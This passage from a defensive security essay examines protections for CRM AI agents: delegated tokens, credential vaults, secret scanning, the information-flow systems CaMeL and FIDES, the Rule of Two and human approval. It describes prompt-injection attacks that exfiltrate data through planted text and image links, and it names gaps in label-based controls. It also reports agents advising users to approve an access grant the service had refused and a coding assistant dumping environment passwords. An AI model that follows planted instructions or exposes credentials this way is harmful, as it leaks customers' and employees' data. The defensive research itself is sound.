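The attack could still succeed after a refusal, because in 49 of the 53 runs where the service refused an access grant, the agent's final answer listed approving it as a next step for the user. An employee who followed that advice would grant the access personally, much like the employees who authorized a fake Data Loader after a phone call. Allowing only administrators to approve new connectors would deal with both problems, though Hossen did not test this.

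### Jobs with no user, and users who can open everything

Delegated identity cannot limit a job that runs without an employee. A nightly check for overdue cases, for example, cannot be restricted to one employee's 400 records, so Model Context Protocol lets programs obtain tokens on their own behalf. The company can instead limit the job to the data and actions it needs. The check may need all 200,000 customers, but only their customer number, case status and due date. With 50 fields per record, that is 600,000 of ten million values, and none is in a free-text field where someone might have pasted a key. The company can also let the job send its results only to a fixed internal list and give it no other write access.

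An agent that starts when a customer's email arrives could be limited to that customer's record. The sender's address is weak proof of identity, as BodySnatcher showed for employees, so the agent should reply only to the address already stored in the CRM. A forged email would then trigger a reply to the real customer. This protection fails if the agent can edit stored addresses, as Einstein could.

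Some jobs may not need to run unattended. Of the 62 applications that Li, Tian and Jin studied, 43 needed data only during installation or when the user did something, and 19 needed it on a schedule. Most of the scheduled ones could wait until the user was next online. These were ordinary applications, whereas companies often buy AI agents specifically to work unattended.

A second objection is that detailed policies take too much work. The Claude connectors that PromptArmor reviewed averaged about 15 tools each, so a company with 20 connectors might have 300 tools to assess, and vendors keep adding more. This is a strong argument against writing a separate policy for every task, but a weaker one against delegated tokens, which reuse the permissions that the CRM's administrators already maintain for human users. A company can also start with the few tools that read customer records or send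 data out, and block new tools until someone reviews them.

Software that writes the policies would save more work but introduce its own mistakes. People rarely complain about a policy that is too broad, so a company that relies on generated policies should test them with requests they are supposed to block. Hossen's test with two similar account names is a good model.

Delegated tokens offer little protection when the user has wide access, and this problem has no complete solution. If a sales director may open all 200,000 records, a delegated token puts none of them out of the assistant's reach, and planted text can make the assistant retrieve any of them, even when the task needs only one. The ServiceNow attack in which one agent recruited another worked this way, because the agents were using an administrator's permissions. The director could use the assistant through a second account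 with ordinary access, or the CRM could recognize when the assistant is acting and apply a daily limit to it but not to the director. Both measures make the assistant less useful, because questions about the whole sales pipeline require access to all of it.

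## 2025 and 2026: keeping credentials and hostile text away from the agent's decisions

Even when every permission limit works and the support employee's question returns exactly one customer record, that record may contain an API key that the customer pasted into a case. The key then enters the model's context. The case may also contain planted instructions, which can steer any call the employee is allowed to make. Token scopes and consent gates solve neither problem, because the employee is allowed to read the record and make the call.

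### How keys get into the model's context

Stray keys can come from the agent's own software as well as from documents. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent a new ability. The researchers took a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills listed in February 2026 on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and searched them for code or instructions that handled credentials carelessly. They then ran the 3,156 skills flagged by the search in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using traceable dummy keys.

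They found 520 skills (3.1%) that exposed credentials, with 1,708 issues in total. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written. Debug logging caused 1,007 of the 1,371 issues caused by carelessness (73.5%), or 59% of the total. Typically, a developer adds a line that prints a token while testing the script and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the screen of whoever ran the program. But an agent's software captures everything a script prints and adds it to the model's context, where a user's question or a planted instruction can extract the token.

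Another 249 issues were credentials that developers had written directly into published files. Developers fixed 91.6% of these after the researchers reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. The owner of an exposed credential has to replace it, because deleting it from the original doesn't remove it from the copies.

The 3.1% may be too low, because the code analysis followed credentials only within single functions and only in Python and JavaScript. But a token in a model's context has not yet been stolen. Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the skills as leaking during normal execution, but their breakdown lists 237 skills as behaving normally until the test included planted text.

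An agent can also collect secrets during ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports an incident described by the network-security vendor NordLayer. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, exposing production passwords and human-resources tokens. Udinmwen connects this with agents' lack of lasting memory. Because a warning in one session may have no effect in the next, a dependable fix has to be outside the model.

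### Keeping the connector's key in a vault

A credential vault keeps the connector's key out of everything the agent can read:

1. An administrator stores the key in the vault and records which service it is for.
2. The agent receives the connector's name, but not the key.
3. To fetch a record, the agent requests a call through that connector.
4. A broker, which is a program outside the agent's reach, attaches the key if the call is going to the recorded service.
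5. The service returns the data, and the agent receives it without the key.

The CRM connector in the first section already worked much like this, because ordinary software attached the token after the model proposed a call. Agents that write and run their own code are harder to protect, because that code can read files and environment variables on the machine where it runs. FINOS's *Credential harvesting via agent tools and storage*, an entry in a draft catalogue from a financial-industry software foundation, also recommends brokering secrets where the agent can't access them.

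In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in the isolated environment the product gives agents. The code made a GitHub request that required a key, then looked for the key in environment variables, common file locations and its own copy of the request. It also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and two unrelated services.

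All 16 probes gave the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded, and the key appeared nowhere the researchers looked. However, one of the two connectors failed because the vault put its key in a request header, while the service required it in the address. The failure didn't leak any secrets.

Kenney and colleagues chose the probes used to test their own company's product, and 16 probes can't rule out other hiding places. They did not test redirects, OAuth token renewal or an attack on the service receiving the key. They rightly call the work a functional evaluation, not a certification.

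They also rated several risks before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. They judged that the risk from a connector with too much access falls only from 20 to 15. This makes sense because an attacker who plants text doesn't need to obtain the key if the broker will attach it to the call anyway. If the key opens 200,000 customer records, the agent can still request any of them. They lowered their rating for keys pasted into prompts much further, from 25 to 4, which seems generous. A vault gives employees a better place for a key, but they can still paste it into the chat.

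A vault also keeps many keys in one place, and hiding them from the model doesn't protect them from someone who has broken into the broker. The Drift and Klue thieves went to the places where vendors kept or used their customers' tokens. The Klue attacker added code to the service that ran the connections, which sat roughly where a broker would.

### Passwords written in documents

A vault can protect only the keys stored in it. When the support employee asks about a case, the broker attaches the CRM's key and the CRM returns the case. If the customer wrote a password in a comment, the password enters the model's context as ordinary text.

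Secret scanning searches files and tickets for credentials so that their owners can remove and replace them. Apiiro, an application-security vendor, found 1,122 public Claude Code settings files that contained real secrets. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of these files (50%), the scanner TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), and neither flagged 215 (19%).

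Running both scanners was worthwhile, since together they flagged 907 files (81%). If their misses had been independent, the expected number of files missed by both would have been

$$1{,}122 \times \frac{558}{1{,}122} \times \frac{479}{1{,}122} \approx 238,$$

slightly more than the actual 215. So these two scanners did not share many blind spots. The true miss rate may be higher, because the total includes only files in which Apiiro had found a secret.

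Scanners usually look for a known prefix or a long random string. The files recorded commands, and Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that a password typed into a command looks like an ordinary word. A password in a customer's sentence probably does too. Scanning works better on keys with a fixed format, such as AWS keys, which are also the easiest for a thief to search for.

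Redaction uses similar detection during retrieval. Software between the tool and the model replaces anything that looks like a credential with a placeholder. Chen and colleagues recommend it for the output of scripts, and it could also cover old tickets that nobody has cleaned up. It misses the same credentials a scanner does, and it sometimes removes what the user wanted, such as the API key the developer asked for in the Slack AI attack. With redaction, the attacker's link would not have contained the key, and Slack AI could have pointed the developer to the message that did. Having to open that message is a small inconvenience compared with having the key stolen.

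Rotation means replacing a credential so that old copies stop working. If a company replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who copies it at a random time can use it for 45 days on average. That is plenty of time for an attacker who searches stolen records immediately. But a 90-day schedule would have disabled every key copied in the Drift theft by mid-November 2025, two months before Grubhub confirmed a breach that reportedly used the stolen data. When a company knows that a key has entered a chat or log, it should replace the key at once.

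### CaMeL and FIDES: labels instead of filters

None of these measures prevents planted text from steering a permitted call. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. Filters reduce the chance of an injection, but an attacker can keep looking for wording that gets past them.

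Information-flow control is designed on the assumption that some planted text will influence the agent. Software labels data by its source and uses the labels to determine which calls the agent may make, so it doesn't have to judge whether a passage is malicious.

CaMeL, a research system that a team from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains how it divides the work. A privileged model plans the task and can call tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads that text and returns values, such as a name or a date, but can't call tools.

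In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program from the user's request. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before sensitive tool calls. Planted text can corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program.

The program has to handle each tool's output before the privileged model has seen any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, reports that this required documenting the structure of every tool's output, and describes the work as a modest, one-time job. That may be optimistic for a company with hundreds of tools, since vendors often change their connectors after approval.

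FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner choose its next step as results arrive. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels:

- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. If any part of a text is untrusted, the whole text is.
- **Confidentiality** can be a list of the people who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one record, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

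Before a tool call runs, FIDES can apply two checks. A consequential action, such as changing a record, must depend only on trusted data. A call that sends data must go only to people who may read it. If $S$ is the set of permitted readers and $R$ the set of recipients, the second condition is

$$R \subseteq S.$$

If the planner read every result directly, one web form would make its whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only their names, so the planner can pass variables to tools without reading their contents. A company can also set separate rules for different parts of a call, such as requiring a trusted recipient for an email while allowing untrusted text in its body.

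When the planner needs a fact from the hidden text, a quarantined model can give it a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker a single bit of influence, which is too little to carry an instruction. Ten such answers allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so the company still has to consider what the planner will do with them.

### One hostile lead, step by step

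Suppose that a stranger submits a web form with planted instructions to collect other customers' records and send them out. An employee asks the agent to summarize the new lead for an account manager. With variables in use, a system like FIDES would handle the request as follows:

1. The agent fetches the lead. The CRM created the record number and date, so the software labels them as trusted. The stranger typed the name and message, so it labels those as untrusted. Only sales staff may read the lead.
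2. The software puts the untrusted fields into variables. The planner sees the record number, the date and the variables' names.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize the message. That model may follow the planted instructions, but without tools it can only produce a bad summary.
4. The planner sends the summary to the account manager. The employee named the recipient, and the account manager may read the lead, so the call passes.

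The planner never reads the stranger's instructions, so they can't make it search for other customers.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental release of FIDES in the company's toolkit for building agents. It also describes a harder case, in which the planner does read the hostile text. A public bug report leads the agent to open a private file and try to post its contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but blocks the comment, because the context now contains private data and the comment would be public.

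The same would happen with the lead. The planner might follow the instructions and retrieve other customers' records, since the employee is allowed to read them. The context would then contain both untrusted text and confidential data. An email to the stranger would fail both checks, because untrusted text had influenced the call and the stranger is not allowed to read the data.

ForcedLeak and SalesBleed worked without an email tool, however, because data could leave when the employee's browser loaded an image in the agent's answer. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, but they explain that a developer can extend the check to answers. A CRM agent needs this extended check if its answers can display images or links, and it should treat every outside address in an answer as a recipient.

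The summary can also carry a phishing link to the account manager without breaking either rule. Because the summary is labeled untrusted, the software could at least remove its links or mark the text as coming from outside.

### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that the labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the company's data that differ only in their secrets, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the calls the agent made. The property requires that

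$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2),$$

where $=_{\mathbf{L}}$ means that an outsider can't tell the two apart. For a fixed sequence of calls, then, changing a secret changes nothing that the outsider can see. The agent can't copy a customer's phone number into a message to a stranger.

The property doesn't cover which calls the agent makes. If an agent emails a supplier only when a certain customer is about to cancel, the supplier can learn this from the email's arrival, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret. This is a reasonable compromise for customer lists, which are too long to leak easily through a few choices.

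The checks also depend on correct labels. Microsoft's experimental release treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads web-form leads, the checks will let a stranger's text influence any action. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft has asked developers whether that default would suit them.

CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program in which a public flag starts as true and becomes false only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the flag as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Data can also leak when ordinary software retries a blocked program. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so 128 attempts could reveal a 128-bit key.

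Both leaks require the privileged model to write an unusual program, and CaMeL's design should keep an outsider's text from dictating one. The leaks are still a good reason to want mathematical proof, which CaMeL lacks. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and verified its guarantees with proof-checking software. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks. These failures show that software proven to enforce its rules can still be vulnerable to attacks the rules don't forbid.

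### Security against completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. The benchmark's attacks plant instructions in the data the agent reads. The table gives their results with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model. The completion rates are for runs without attacks, and the averages weight the four environments equally.

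| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES's task completion rate was about eight percentage points higher than that of a basic planner with the same checks, but about 34 points lower than that of an unprotected agent. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, used FIDES's variables better and raised completion on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Later models may narrow the gap further.

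Even with better models, the checks will block some legitimate tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks prevent. A CRM agent told to follow any instructions in a customer's email would have the same problem.

The zeros also need qualification. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but the researchers dismissed them after manual review. They had also labelled as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack targets, whereas a company has to choose its labels without knowing where an attacker will write.

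Later tests of CaMeL found a similar trade-off. Garby and colleagues report that turning on its policy checks halved its task completion in the banking environment. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted all the selected older attacks even without a defence, so a perfect score on those attacks is now little evidence that a defence works. Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. One competing defence let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single successful attack.

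On those numbers alone, many companies would reasonably prefer the competitor. The case for CaMeL depends on attackers who adapt to a defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, notes that adaptive attacks have pushed success rates above 90% against defences that rely on the model's own handling of text. It tested Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, and found that the attack success rate was 4.2% before the adaptive attack and 2.6% under it. The test had only three repetitions and did not include CaMeL, so CaMeL's expected advantage against adaptive attackers is plausible but was not measured. The paper also cites the AgentDyn benchmark, in which Progent, CaMeL and a third system had trouble assigning suitable policies and blocked too much legitimate work.

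### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, takes much less work to apply because nobody has to label data. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

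The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changing data. It therefore covers the attack that made Einstein change email addresses inside the CRM.

A single connector can break the rule. Willison (2025) cites Atlassian's MCP server, which could read private data, take in support tickets from outsiders and post replies to them. He considers any MCP server that combines all three abilities insecure by design, so he found it hard to see what Atlassian could fix.

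The rule is especially restrictive for a CRM because customer records are private, and leads and cases contain text that strangers wrote. An agent that reads all of these freely already has the two properties the rule allows, so it may summarize cases for an employee but may not update a record, send an email or load an external image. An agent that answers customers by itself would break the rule.

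Splitting the job between two agents can recover some of the lost autonomy. The first reads the stranger's message and selects a product and region from fixed lists. The second receives only those choices, looks up the responsible salesperson and sends a notice. If the first agent passes on a free-text summary instead, the summary can include planted instructions, and the split offers little protection.

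### Human approval and its cost in attention

Human approval lets an agent keep all three properties, and it can work. In Zenity Labs' test on Cursor, an approval step was the only safeguard against sending the dummy cloud credentials to the attacker's server. But if an agent made 200 calls a day and each took ten seconds to check, an employee would spend about 33 minutes a day approving calls, nearly all of them harmless.

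To reduce approval fatigue, Claude Code lets users avoid this work by giving a standing approval, such as "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic's documentation explains that these approvals go into a local settings file. When an approval covered an exact command, the file also stored any password in that command. According to iTnews, this is how the secrets that Apiiro found got into the files. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, but one organization confirmed that its key had been live.

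Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, argued that users must have added the files to GitHub manually, because Claude Code configures the version-control software to ignore them. Cybernews reports that this protection doesn't carry over when the project is moved to another machine, and that Claude had co-authored the relevant change in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, though users may have approved those changes.

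A company can reduce the demand on employees' attention by asking them to approve only calls that break a rule. Microsoft's release of FIDES can turn a blocked call into an approval request that shows the tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft acknowledges that these requests are still coarse. An employee who sees only that the call involved an email tool and confidential data has little basis for a decision, and may approve it to get the work done. The request should also show the recipient and the records, since most employees would refuse to email 40 customers' details to an address they had never seen.
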